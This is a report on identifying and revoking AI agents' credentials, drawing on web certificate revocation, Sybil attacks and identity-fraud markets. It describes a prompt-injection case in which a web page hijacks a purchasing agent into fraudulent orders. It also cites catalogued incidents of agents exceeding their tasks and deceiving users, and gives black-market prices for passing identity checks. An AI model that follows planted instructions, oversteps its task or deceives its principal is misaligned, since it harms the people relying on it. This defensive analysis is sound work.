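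A sanction does the least collateral damage when it is applied to the lowest level that contains the fault, whether that is a stolen key, a hijacked copy, a defective model or a fraudulent company. Even a supplier that knows which level is at fault needs a credential that identifies that level, and many agents don't have one.

### How attribution breaks

#### Agents that use a person's credentials

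People commonly share their passwords with agents. NIST warns that this leaves gaps in accountability, because the service can't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. The same happens when an agent runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account. If that agent orders the twelve laptops, the supplier's records will show that the employee ordered them. Revoking the login then locks out the employee and every agent that uses it.

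Sharing credentials appears to be the norm. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software vendor Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. An API key is a fixed password for a program. It does not prove who is using it, often gives broad access and may stay valid for years. The number of credentials makes this hard to fix. An analysis of 27 million identities belonging to programs and machines found 144 for every human identity.

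A vault can reduce the damage by keeping the real credential and giving the agent only a reference to it. The vault then makes the call itself or issues a token for that one call. A thief who copies the agent's memory gets nothing usable, and the company can cut off one agent by cancelling its reference without interrupting the others. The supplier may still see only the company's shared account, so it would depend on the company to identify the agent responsible.

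#### Many copies with one credential

Copies create a similar problem without involving a person. If all 200 purchasing agents hold the same private key, each can produce valid signatures, and a supplier cannot distinguish them cryptographically. Proof of possession does not help here, because it protects against a thief who has copied a token but not the key, and the owner has given the key to every copy.

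The supplier may notice that one "agent" is ordering from several places at once, and could then limit how fast any credential may order. A limit slows the whole fleet, including the honest copies, and does not identify the copy at fault. Keys that cannot leave their hardware would help more, provided the issuer registers each key separately.

Owners can also create this confusion deliberately. When agents vote or rate one another, a system that counts credentials counts the fleet once, while one that counts running copies can give a single owner 200 votes. The owner can get much the same advantage in the first system by obtaining 200 credentials. Giving each copy its own identity therefore solves the attribution problem but does not prevent Sybil attacks.

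#### Chains of delegation

Suppose an employee asks a planning agent to equip a new office. The planning agent asks a purchasing agent to buy furniture, and the purchasing agent asks a shipping company's agent to arrange delivery. The rule that should govern such a chain is that no agent can pass on more authority than it received:

S_n ⊆ S_(n−1) ⊆ … ⊆ S_0

S_0 is the set of actions the employee permitted, and S_n is the set permitted to the agent at step n. If the employee allowed purchases up to $5,000, the planning agent may pass on a limit of $2,000 but not $10,000.

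An OAuth extension handles the first step well. The agent exchanges the employee's token for a new one that names both the employee and the agent, so the next service can tell that an agent is acting and for whom. But Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that could prove, at the third or fourth step, which person had authorised which agent to do what. No widely used token format records the whole chain in verifiable form. Organisations also describe permissions in different terms, so the shipping company's software can't automatically check whether its permission is narrower than the one before it.

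In Web Bot Auth, a request can include several signatures, and a later signer can cover an earlier signature to show that it was present, but Meunier and Major state that this does not express delegation or consent. An agent's call to a tool through MCP also includes no verifiable link to the permission that justified it. NIST mentions tokens under development that would pass permissions along a chain and narrow them at each step.

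Until something like that is in use, investigators must piece the chain together from each organisation's logs, which may differ in format and content. In the Gravitee survey, only 24.4% of organisations said they could fully observe how their agents communicated with one another. A supplier that receives a fraudulent order through a chain of agents can reliably identify only the last one, which may have done nothing except forward the order. Revoking that agent's credential punishes an intermediary, and the agent that started the fraud can use another.

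A complete record would also create a privacy risk. Flanagan notes that linking every step to a person could let services track that person across the web, and that a service can confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it.

### Valid credentials and the principal's intent

The agent that a web page tricked into ordering twelve laptops still passes every check the supplier makes on its credential. Its private key has not changed, its token has not expired, its scope includes laptops, and its signature is genuine. But the agent is now following a stranger's instructions. Otsuka and colleagues call this puppeteering. The identity system cannot detect that somebody else has taken control, so it would not by itself prompt a revocation.

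Stronger binding does not solve this, because the attack changed what the agent read and left its code unchanged. A trusted execution environment can correctly confirm that the agent's program is the one the company installed, and a fingerprint of the model would also match.

Agents also depart from their principals' wishes even when no attacker is involved. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is, since it contains only cases that somebody noticed and documented. But it does show that an agent can work against its own user, and the agent can hold a valid credential while doing so.

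A signature shows that a particular key signed a message, but the supplier can't tell from it what the principal intended. The principal expressed that intent in a conversation that the supplier has never read and that may have been vague. A token with a narrow scope records part of the intent. One limited to paper, or to $500, would have prevented the laptop purchase. But no list of permissions can anticipate every circumstance, and a company that tried to write one would lose much of the benefit of having an agent. Otsuka and colleagues leave open whether intent can be proved cryptographically. They suggest connecting the two approaches, so that unusual behaviour during a session triggers revocation even though the credential still looks valid.

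Identity is still useful for assigning liability. Flanagan considers this perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, since somebody has to bear the loss when it exceeds its budget or buys something its user told it not to. A supplier that has shipped twelve laptops to a stranger's address can't learn from the token why the agent ordered them, but it knows whom to contact if the token names the wholesale company.

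## How a revocation reaches the services that must enforce it

Suppose the supplier contacts the wholesale company, and the issuer revokes the credential of the agent that ordered the laptops. Other suppliers will accept the agent's token until the news reaches them or the token runs out. A simple formula gives the harm in the meantime:

harmful actions after the decision = action rate × remaining time of acceptance

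Suppose an agent makes 10 harmful requests a second using a one-hour token that nobody rechecks. If the issuer revokes the token just after granting it, the agent can still make up to 36,000 requests before the token expires. If the revocation is equally likely to come at any point in the hour, the agent has half an hour left on average, enough for 18,000 more requests. The wholesale company's purchasing agent places only 50 orders a day, so it would place about two in a full hour.

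The formula counts time from the decision to revoke, but the whole exposure window also includes the time spent noticing the misconduct and deciding what to do. Web browsers have dealt with both parts of this problem since the 1990s, and researchers have measured the results in detail.

### How the web spreads revocations

A website's certificate comes from a certificate authority. Browsers trust a small set of root authorities, which vouch for intermediate authorities, which in turn vouch for websites. Anyone who steals a site's private key can impersonate the site until its certificate expires or browsers refuse it.

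The oldest way to spread a revocation is to publish a list. In the system described by *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015), the certificate authority signs a file containing the serial number of each revoked certificate, the date and sometimes a reason. Each certificate includes the address of its list. To check one certificate, the browser has to download the whole list and look for the serial number. Half of the 2,800 lists in the study were smaller than 900 bytes, but those covered few certificates. The list for the median certificate was 51 KB, and the largest list was 76 MB.

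The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the download with a live query. The browser sends a certificate's serial number, and the authority returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", usually in less than 1 KB. The browser must wait for the answer before loading the page. Adam Langley, a Chrome engineer, reported on the blog ImperialViolet (2012) that successful queries took a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second. The query also reveals to the authority which website the user is visiting. Browsers can store an answer, typically for days, but a browser that relies on a stored "good" will miss any later revocation until that answer expires.

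With OCSP stapling, the website fetches the signed answer and sends it with its certificate. This removes most of the delay and the privacy problem. However, each site's administrator has to turn stapling on, and in March 2015 only about 3% of certificates had stapling support on every server that hosted them. A thief using a stolen key can also leave the answer out, so stapling protects only users whose browsers require one.

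A browser's maker can instead collect revocations and push them to every user in advance. Google did this for Chrome with a file called the CRLSet, which it limited to 250 KB. Most of the revocations that made it into the file appeared within a day of the authority publishing them, and more than 90% within two days. But the file had room for very few, and only 0.35% of the 11.5 million revoked certificates that Liu and colleagues found ever appeared in it. Even for the thousand most popular websites, it included only 41 of 392 revoked certificates.

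Better compression has largely solved the size problem. Liu and colleagues suggested using a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a revoked certificate but sometimes flags a good one. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a more advanced system of this kind, which the company added to its Firefox browser in 2025. Authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, so Mozilla can find the false alarms in advance and correct them. According to Mozilla, Firefox can now store every revocation on the user's computer, with about 300 KB of updates a day.

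The last method is to issue certificates that expire soon. An authority cuts off a site by not renewing the site's certificate. Browsers refuse the old one once it expires, so nobody has to distribute or look up revocation information.

### Why browsers accepted certificates they could not check

Lists and live queries both depend on a server that may not answer. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* defines two ways a browser can handle a certificate whose status it can't determine. The browser treats the certificate as invalid under "hard fail" and as valid under "soft fail". Engineers also call these failing closed and failing open.

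Most browsers failed open, for commercial reasons. If a browser failed closed, an outage at one authority would make every website that used that authority unreachable. Users would blame the browser, especially if a competing browser loaded the same page. Browser makers also argued that failing closed would give attackers more reason to knock the authorities' servers offline. Liu and colleagues replied that authorities could protect themselves by distributing copies of their answers across many servers, as large websites do with their pages.

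A browser that fails open accepts a certificate when it can't complete the revocation check, which makes the check almost useless against the attacks it is meant to stop. To impersonate a website, an attacker usually has to control part of the victim's connection, for example by running the wireless network in a café. The same attacker can block the revocation check, and the browser then accepts the stolen certificate. Langley compared these soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Langley also told users in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) that turning the checks on would make them no safer.

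Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system against 244 arrangements of certificates. With default settings, no browser both checked every certificate for revocation and refused those whose status was unavailable. Internet Explorer did the most checks, and no mobile browser did any. The two Android browsers tested asked websites for stapled answers but accepted the certificates even when the answer was "revoked". Browsers rarely checked and website administrators rarely revoked, so browser makers and administrators could each argue that the other's inaction left little point in acting.

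A supplier that deals with agents is in a better position than a browser. It checks the agent's credential over its own connection to the issuer, which a dishonest customer normally can't block without overloading the issuer's servers. When the issuer is unreachable, the supplier could also vary its response by order, for example accepting one for paper but holding one for laptops.

### Delays before anyone publishes a revocation

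The response to Heartbleed, a software flaw disclosed in April 2014, showed how slowly people revoke certificates even in an emergency. The flaw, in the widely used encryption program OpenSSL, let anyone read parts of a server's memory, possibly including its private key, without leaving a trace. Up to 17% of secure web servers were vulnerable. Their owners needed to fix the software, obtain a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate.

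Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, tracked the certificates of the million most popular web domains. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, owners had not replaced 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 87%. Of the certificates that owners replaced because of Heartbleed, 60% remained unrevoked, so anyone who had stolen the old key could still use it. In 4.1% of the replacements, the new certificate used the same key, so replacing it gave no protection against a stolen key.

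Authorities had refreshed 95% of the lists within the previous 24 hours, so outdated lists were not the main cause of delay. Revocations fell sharply every weekend, which suggests that they depended on people to act, either the owners or the authorities' staff.

The owners of certificates exposed by Heartbleed were victims with every reason to cooperate. In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) studied a case closer to punishment, the revocation of certificates used to sign malware. Software publishers sign Windows programs so that users can check their source. Some malware signers use stolen certificates, and others obtain their own from an authority or on a black market. Revocation is the main defence against both.

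For 254 certificates that were used to sign malware and eventually revoked, certificate authorities published the revocation an average of 171 days after the signed malware was first detected. The median delay was 38 days and the longest was more than four years. Industry rules required authorities to revoke a certificate within seven days of a report, unless the owner had good reason for a delay. Kim and colleagues also estimated that a major antivirus company and a large malware database together covered only about 36.5% of the certificates in use for signing malware, and the true share may have been lower.

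For agents, these delays could matter far more than the lifetime of a token. At 10 actions a second, a 38-day delay allows about 33 million harmful actions, compared with at most 36,000 in the last hour of a token. Shortening the token's lifetime to one minute would prevent about 0.1% of these actions. A supplier will probably notice unpaid orders sooner than antivirus companies notice hidden malware, but it still has to report them, and somebody has to act on the report.

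#### Actions taken before the revocation

Signed programs raise a further problem because they can remain valid after the certificate expires, if a trusted timestamp proves that the publisher signed them while the certificate was still good. When an authority revokes the certificate, it therefore has to choose a date from which signatures no longer count. Choosing the day the certificate was issued also invalidates every legitimate program the publisher signed with it, while choosing a later date may leave some malware valid.

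Certificate authorities set the revocation date later than the day they issued the certificate in 83% of the revocations that Kim and colleagues examined. In a smaller group of 891 such cases, the date was too late for 45 certificates, so 250 malicious programs remained valid.

When an issuer revokes an agent's identity, the notice should include the suspected start of the misconduct as well as the date of the decision. If a web page hijacked a company's purchasing agent on Tuesday and the company noticed on Friday, suppliers would need to know which orders to cancel. Cancelling every order the agent had ever placed would be safe but wasteful, while cancelling only Friday's would let three days of fraud through.

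Windows also failed open, generally running a program without a warning if it couldn't determine the certificate's status. For 788 certificates, there was no address at which to check. One reseller had closed its certificate business and let the web domain for its revocation list lapse. The domain was for sale when Kim and colleagues wrote, and they withheld its name because a buyer could have interfered with revocation. When issuers of agent credentials close down, somebody will need to keep their revocation records available.

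### The web's move away from live queries

The web has since moved from live queries to pushed lists and shorter lifetimes. In August 2023, the CA/Browser Forum, the industry's standards body, made published lists compulsory and OCSP optional (Smallstep, *OCSP vs CRL Explained*). Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason and the cost of running the service as another. At its peak that year, the service received about 340 billion queries a month. According to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* (2025), those queries made no one safer, because browsers either ignored the protocol or used it in a way that gave no protection.

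The change temporarily left some revocations unenforced. One user reported in Mozilla's *Bug 1429800* that current versions of Firefox accepted revoked Let's Encrypt certificates. The new certificates no longer supported OCSP, and CRLite was apparently not yet being enforced. When one revocation method replaces another, the relying services need to be ready before the issuer turns off the old one.

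Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. In 2025, a certificate could last up to 398 days. The CA/Browser Forum voted that April to reduce the maximum to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. If a thief steals a key at a random point in the life of a maximum-length certificate and nobody revokes the certificate, it stays valid for another 199 days on average under the 398-day limit, and about 24 days under the 47-day limit.

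Short lifetimes also avoid some of the disruption of mass revocations, which issuers can be reluctant to carry out. In 2020, Let's Encrypt found a bug in one of its checks and announced it would revoke more than 3 million certificates. According to *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021), it revoked 1.7 million. Revoking a certificate that a website still uses can make the site unreachable. Revoking thousands of agents at once would likewise interrupt their legitimate work.

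### Short-lived tokens and the refusal to renew them

Agents can use much shorter lifetimes than websites because software can fetch a new token every few minutes. The table applies the exposure formula to an agent that makes 10 harmful requests a second, assuming services never recheck the token.

| Token lifetime | Most actions after the decision | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 300 |
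| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 18,000 |
| 24 hours | 864,000 | 432,000 |
| 30 days | 25.9 million | 13 million |
| 365 days | 315 million | 158 million |

These figures hold only if the issuer refuses to renew the token. If the agent's software requests a new one every five minutes and the issuer's software always grants it, the agent can continue indefinitely despite each token's short lifetime. Renewal is normally automatic because nobody could approve so many requests by hand, so the issuer has to check a list of suspended agents each time it renews a token. This is easier than notifying every supplier because the issuer keeps the list itself, but somebody still has to add the agent to it.

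A short token lifetime also makes the system fail closed. If tokens last five minutes and the issuer's servers go down for ten, every honest agent stops working. With one-hour tokens, only agents whose tokens came due for renewal during the outage would stop. The company has to weigh the extra harm a revoked agent could do with a longer-lived token against the disruption from an outage.

Services that check an agent's credential at every action don't have to rely on it expiring. In *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity*, Sharif (2026) proposes certificates that last from one hour to 365 days, depending on the agent's job. He also proposes that services query the certificate's status by OCSP at every interaction, and that the authority update its answers within 60 seconds of a revocation. A fast agent could make at most about 600 more requests after a revocation. The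 proposal is one person's draft, not an internet standard.

If each agent made 10 requests a second, 14,000 agents would generate 140,000 checks a second, as many as Let's Encrypt handled for much of the web. Let's Encrypt managed this load because a network of other servers held copies of its answers, so only about 15,000 queries a second reached its own machines. But a copy can be out of date. Stapling, which Sharif also recommends, has the same problem, because an agent could keep presenting an old "good" answer until it expired. The draft sets no limit on how long an answer may last.

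Sharif adds a kill switch, a web address through which an authorised person can order the platform running an agent to stop it at once. If the platform can't reach the address, it must treat the agent as revoked. This prevents an attacker from keeping a rogue agent running by blocking the address, but it also lets an attacker stop a legitimate agent by blocking it. The switch works only if the platform cooperates, so it is no use against a fraudster who runs the platform.

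Credentials can also be limited by the number of operations instead of by time, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests. A token valid for 100 requests allows at most 100 harmful ones, however fast the agent works and however late the revocation arrives. A single supplier can easily count the uses of its own token. If many suppliers accept the same token, they need a shared count, because otherwise the agent could make 100 requests to each of them.

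### Shared signals between services

An issuer can also notify services as soon as it revokes a credential. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, has published the Shared Signals Framework, which defines how one organisation sends security events to another in nearly real time. When the wholesale company's identity service revokes the purchasing agent's credential, it could send a message to every supplier that has arranged to receive one. Each supplier would then end the agent's session without waiting for the token to expire. A related protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, lets the identity service send a supplier a command to withdraw an account's authorisation.

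This would reduce the time a revoked token is still accepted from an hour to perhaps a few seconds, without a query at every action. But signals fail open by default. A supplier that misses a message can't tell that anything was revoked, so it continues to accept the token. Short token lifetimes are a useful backstop because they limit the harm from a lost message.

Signals also reach only the services that have subscribed, so they suit a company and its regular suppliers. On the open internet, the agent can take its token to a shop that hasn't subscribed, and that shop will have to make its own query or wait for the token to expire.

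Pushed lists like CRLite could fill part of this gap, because a shop could download one compact file covering agents from many issuers. The method relies on a public record of all existing certificates. Sharif recommends that authorities log agent certificates publicly, but acknowledges that this would reveal how many agents a company runs and what they are allowed to do.

### Revocation down a delegation chain

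If the company in the earlier example revokes the planning agent, the authority that the purchasing agent and the shipping company's agent derived from it should also end. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls this problem "largely unsolved."

How hard it is to spread a revocation depends on how agents pass on authority. In one design, an agent asks a central server for a narrower token to give to its helper. The server can record which token came from which and, when the company revokes the first agent, cancel that agent's token and all those derived from it. This adds a short delay to every delegation. Other token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent restrict a copy of its own token and hand it over without contacting a server. This is faster and works across organisations, but the issuer may not know that the copy exists, so it can't tell services to refuse it.

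A supplier can deal with such copies by checking every link in the chain, as Sharif recommends, and refusing the request if any has been revoked. Browsers are supposed to do the same with intermediate authorities, but in 2015 Firefox in most cases checked only the website's own certificate for revocation, so it could miss a revoked intermediate authority. For a chain of three agents, the supplier needs three checks, possibly with three issuers, and has to decide what to do if an issuer doesn't answer.

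Expiry times can also add up along a chain. Suppose each agent's token lasts an hour, suppliers check only the last token, and an agent with a working token can give its helper a fresh one. After the revocation, the planning agent's token works for up to an hour. Just before it expires, the planning agent could authorise the purchasing agent for another hour, and the purchasing agent could later do the same for the shipping agent. The chain could then keep working for up to three hours. At 10 requests a second, that allows 108,000 requests instead of the 36,000 possible in one hour.

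If no token may outlast the one it came from, the limit is one hour again. Macaroons and Biscuits already work this way, because a holder can add restrictions but not remove them. Sharif's draft requires a helper's permissions to be no broader than its parent's, but has no equivalent rule for expiry.

Branching also increases the harm. If the planning agent has 20 helpers, each making 10 requests a second, the group can make 720,000 requests in an hour. Cancelling the whole branch stops all the helpers, including any doing legitimate work. If the issuer cancels only the planning agent's grants, the helpers can keep any authority that came from elsewhere.

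### A stolen key and a dishonest holder

The same revocation mechanism serves two purposes that need different treatment. When someone steals an honest agent's key, the owner reports the theft and wants the key revoked quickly. After Heartbleed, website owners almost always obtained a new certificate before revoking the old one, which kept their sites running.

A dishonest holder has no reason to report anything and benefits from every delay, so the issuer has to revoke the credential without waiting for a report and refuse to replace it. The issuer also needs to find the holder's other credentials, since the holder could switch to one of them. Even Sharif's kill switch is not a ban by itself, because the operator can resume the stopped agent with a new certificate if an authority agrees to issue one. The draft only forbids anyone to reactivate the agent under its old certificate.

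The agent that bought the laptops fits neither case. It would keep following the planted instructions even with a new key. Before obtaining a new credential, the company has to suspend that instance and either remove the instructions from its memory or start a clean copy.

Other services can rarely tell from a revocation why it was made. Most entries on the web's certificate revocation lists give no reason. Even for certificates that owners revoked because of Heartbleed, only 27% of entries included a reason code, and few of those codes indicated a compromised key. A supplier that treated every revocation as evidence of fraud would penalise companies for reporting a theft promptly, and they might then stop reporting. For a revocation to serve also as a warning about an agent's conduct, the issuer has to record whether it was replacing a key, stopping a hijacked instance or excluding the holder.

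## What it costs to return under a new identity

A banned fraudster who applies again as a stranger gets the same treatment as any other newcomer, so the ban has cost only what every newcomer pays. Whether that deters anyone depends on how much one identity earns before services refuse it:

v × N < C

Suppose an offender makes a profit of v on each offence and commits an average of N offences under an identity before services refuse it. C is the value of what the offender gives up to return under a new identity, including money, time and standing. If v × N is larger than C, the offender comes out ahead with each new identity, on average, and has a reason to return after each ban.

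In the earlier example, a purchasing agent placed 100 fraudulent orders before the revocation took effect. If its owner made $20 on each, the identity earned $2,000, and a $25 registration fee would not deter the owner from returning. A filter that stopped nine in ten of those orders would reduce the earnings to $200, so a much lower fee would be enough. Catching offenders sooner also helps. If every offence has the same chance p of ending in a ban, N equals 1/p. In the simulated town with signed records, 31% of crimes ended in a sanction, which would make N a little over three.

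The condition applies to people who want money. A government that runs a propaganda campaign may keep buying identities that earn nothing.

### Why strangers can't prove they are different parties

Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that strangers on a large network have no practical way to prove they are different parties unless a trusted authority vouches for them. The paper is about peer-to-peer systems, whose members store files for one another. Such a system keeps copies of a file with several members so that one dishonest member can't destroy it. If a single party poses as all of those members, which is a Sybil attack, the copies give no protection.

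The argument assumes, in the defenders' favor, that messages always arrive, encryption works, and attackers can't flood the network. Even then, a member can learn about a stranger only from an authority, from its own tests, or from other members.

If there is no authority and the member relies on tests, two strangers can show that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as completing two demanding tasks at once. But each task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with ρ times that member's resources can pass as ρ members. If a cheap phone can complete the task, a server 500 times as powerful can pose as 500 phones. The member must also test everybody at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can finish one task and reuse its resources for the next under another name, any number of times.

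Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose members accept any identity that q existing members vouch for. Once attackers hold q identities, they can vouch for an unlimited number of invented ones. Attackers can also take advantage of honest members testing newcomers at different times. An attacker with the resources of one ordinary member can present a different identity to each group of q honest members, and each group will vouch for the identity it tested. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, the attacker gets 100 identities.

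Without an authority, a system is safe only if all members have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all newcomers at the same time, and a newcomer needs more members to vouch for it than there are faulty or dishonest members. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in any large system. Nearly equal resources are especially unrealistic for agents, since one principal may run a single agent on a laptop and another may run thousands in a data centre.

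A banned offender has an easier task than Douceur's attacker because it needs only one identity at a time. Even if all three conditions held, the offender could abandon the banned identity and use the freed resources to pass the next test as a newcomer. The tests limit how many identities a party can hold at once but don't detect whether it was there before under another identity.

Some systems rely implicitly on an authority. Douceur describes a storage network that identified members partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the organisations that allocate those addresses. A planned change to internet addressing threatened the protection this gave, though the change was unrelated to storage. Web Bot Auth similarly depends on the registrars that sell domain names.

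Having an authority doesn't by itself ensure that each party receives only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for this. In practice, it takes manual or in-person checks, which are slow and expensive, and the authority also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

Most services settle for making additional identities harder to get. The table lists what each defence makes scarce.

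| Defence | What it makes scarce | How an offender gets more |
|---|---|---|
| Registration fee | Money | An agent with a payment account can pay again |
| Computational puzzle | Computing time | An agent can rent another computer |
| Stake | Money that the owner can afford to lock up | The principal can pay again, but loses each deposit after proven misconduct |
| Phone check | Phone numbers | An agent can buy text-message codes online |
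| Document check | Identity papers | The principal can use stolen or borrowed papers |
| Legal registration | Companies, and people who answer for them | The principal can form a shell company |
| One credential per person | Human beings | The principal has to pay or deceive another person |
| Hardware attestation | Approved chips | The principal can buy or rent more machines |
| Trust network | Trust from honest members | An agent can deal honestly for a while, or deceive members |

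### Fees, puzzles and deposits

A fee costs an offender more than an honest user because the offender pays it more often. Google charges $25 once for a full Android developer account, according to Anti-Abuse. That comes to about 3 cents a day for an honest developer who keeps the account for two years, and $12.50 a day for an offender who loses an account every two days. But a fee large enough to deter the $2,000 fraud would cost the wholesale company $400,000 for its 200 honest agents. Actual fees are often tiny. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that opening a programmable account on Ethereum, a public blockchain, uses about 18 times as much metered computation as an ordinary transfer. At recent prices, that costs less than 50 cents.

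A service can require newcomers to solve a puzzle that takes computing time. In Douceur's version, the service sends a random number y, and the newcomer must find values x and z such that a hash of x, y and z joined together ends in n binary zeros. A hash function scrambles its input unpredictably, so the newcomer can only guess repeatedly. Each extra zero doubles the average work, but the service can check the answer with one calculation.

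A computational puzzle at registration works like a one-time fee, because the computer is free for other work once it has solved the puzzle. If solving it takes an hour on a machine that rents for $1 an hour, a new identity costs $1. *SybilControl* has members solve puzzles periodically, and the extra load was manageable in its simulations. Repeated puzzles limit how many identities an attacker can maintain at once, but a returning offender needs only one, and honest members have to keep solving them too.

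A stake distinguishes honest from dishonest owners better than a fee does. An honest owner gets the deposit back and loses only what the money could have earned elsewhere. At 5% interest, deposits of $2,000 for each of the wholesale company's 200 agents would cost it $20,000 a year, while a $2,000 fee per agent would cost it $400,000. A fraudster would lose $2,000 with every ban. Some blockchains already confiscate deposits for misconduct, a penalty called slashing. A rich principal can buy as many identities as it likes, but it risks a separate deposit on each.

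The deposit deters only if somebody can prove the misconduct, and a wrong verdict takes money from an honest owner. The deposit also has to stay locked until the misconduct comes to light. The median delay in revoking malware signers' certificates was 38 days. At that pace, owners who could withdraw their deposits after a month would often recover them before they were caught.

### The market for checked identities

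Many services check a newcomer's phone number, identity papers or company registration. Vendors sell accounts and certificates that have already passed these checks, so getting past them has a market price. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduces an index of what vendors charge for the text-message code needed to open an account on each of more than 500 platforms. In *Issued for Abuse* (2018), Kozák, Kwon and colleagues monitored the black market for code-signing certificates. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal group that signed other criminals' malware for a fee. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* and Vumetric's *Google Play threats on the dark web are big business* (2023) give asking prices for ready-made accounts.

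| What the buyer gets | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message code, United Kingdom | $0.10 on average | University of Cambridge, year to July 2025 |
| Text-message code, United States | $0.26 on average | University of Cambridge, year to July 2025 |
| Text-message code, Japan | $4.93 on average | University of Cambridge, year to July 2025 |
| Account with Amazon's cloud service | $30 to $70 | DomainTools |
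| Google Play developer account | $60 to $200 | Vumetric, 2023 |
| Ordinary code-signing certificate | A few hundred dollars | Kozák and colleagues, 2017 |
| Code-signing certificate with stricter checks | A few thousand dollars | Kozák and colleagues, 2017 |
| Malware signing service | $5,000 to $9,000 | Microsoft, 2026 |

Phone checks are cheap to pass because one SIM card works on hundreds of platforms, so a vendor can sell codes from it repeatedly. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from whether the vendor used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to block. An offender's cost per working account is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. At 26 cents an attempt with no refunds, that would be about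 $1.24 from the worse vendor and 29 cents from the better one, too little to deter the fraudster who makes $2,000 from each identity.

Governments can raise these prices. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025. But if a service accepts phone numbers from any country, a buyer can use one from the cheapest country. Accounts on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the phone number, cost $1.02 and $0.89 on average, compared with $0.10 on X and Instagram. The researchers say campaigns on WhatsApp and Telegram need local numbers, which increases demand.

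Document checks cost much more to defeat, but criminals have defeated them for years. An applicant for a code-signing certificate can deceive the authority by setting up a shell company or impersonating a real one. One shop that Kozák and colleagues monitored for 104 days obtained a new certificate every two days on average and earned $16,150 from selling them. Buyers used certificates quickly. Of the certificates whose signatures the researchers could date, about 45% had signed malware within a month of being issued.

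The buyers also paid for reputation. Windows warns users about programs from unrecognized publishers, including programs signed with an ordinary new certificate. A certificate issued after stricter checks starts with a good reputation, which helps explain why criminals paid thousands of dollars for one and only hundreds for an ordinary one. The price of a Google Play account depended on how many apps and downloads it already had. The cheapest cost $60, more than twice the official fee.

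The Fox Tempest group obtained its certificates from Microsoft, very likely using stolen American and Canadian identities. Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours, but the group created more than 1,000 of them in about a year. Microsoft revoked more than 1,000 certificates and disrupted the service in May 2026. It linked the group to ransomware gangs that had made millions of dollars, so even $9,000 was far less than such customers could expect to gain.

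Legal registration identifies someone a victim can sue. Google Play requires organisations to provide a D-U-N-S number, a nine-digit identifier for businesses, according to Red Hot Cyber. An agent can't register a company because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, it has no legal personality and acts on its principal's authority. The principal has to appear on the register or find somebody who will. If that person gives their real identity, they also risk a lawsuit or prosecution, which can cost far more than setting up another company.

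If a service makes any of these checks only at registration, one person can pass the check and then sell the account to another. DomainTools found a wholesaler offering TikTok accounts that had already passed China's real-name check.

### Counting machines and people

Hardware attestation can tie each new identity to an approved chip. A service could accept one agent per chip and remember banned chips. In 2025, Google launched a similar trial feature for phones, which helps app developers recognise repeat offenders even after they reset their devices. Replacing a phone costs far more than a text-message code, so this could deter petty fraud. But many agents run in data centres, where a principal can rent a different machine for an hour.

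A proof of personhood is a credential that an issuer gives each human being only once, for example after an iris scan. It doesn't have to reveal their name. An agent can't qualify for one, and its principal can't get a second one honestly. If a service requires this proof and bans a person, that person can return only by buying, borrowing or stealing somebody else's credential. The TikTok accounts on sale suggest that a market for such credentials would develop, and the poorest or least careful holders would probably set the price.

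A service can use proof of personhood to limit how many principals it deals with, but not to count agents, because one person can run any number of them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, the security company Wiz found about 1.5 million registered agents and 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site did not limit how quickly owners could register new agents. The actual number of people may be lower than 17,000, since one person could have opened several owner accounts.

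If Moltbook had required proof of personhood and allowed ten agents per person, the 17,000 people who owned agents there could have registered at most 170,000. The cap would limit how many votes or free trials one person could obtain, but not the number of running programs, because many copies can share one agent's credential.

Such a scheme also fits companies poorly. The wholesale company is not a person, so it would have to attach its 200 agents to employees. If the service banned one of those employees over a hijacked agent, that person would still be banned at their next job.

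### Limits drawn from trust networks

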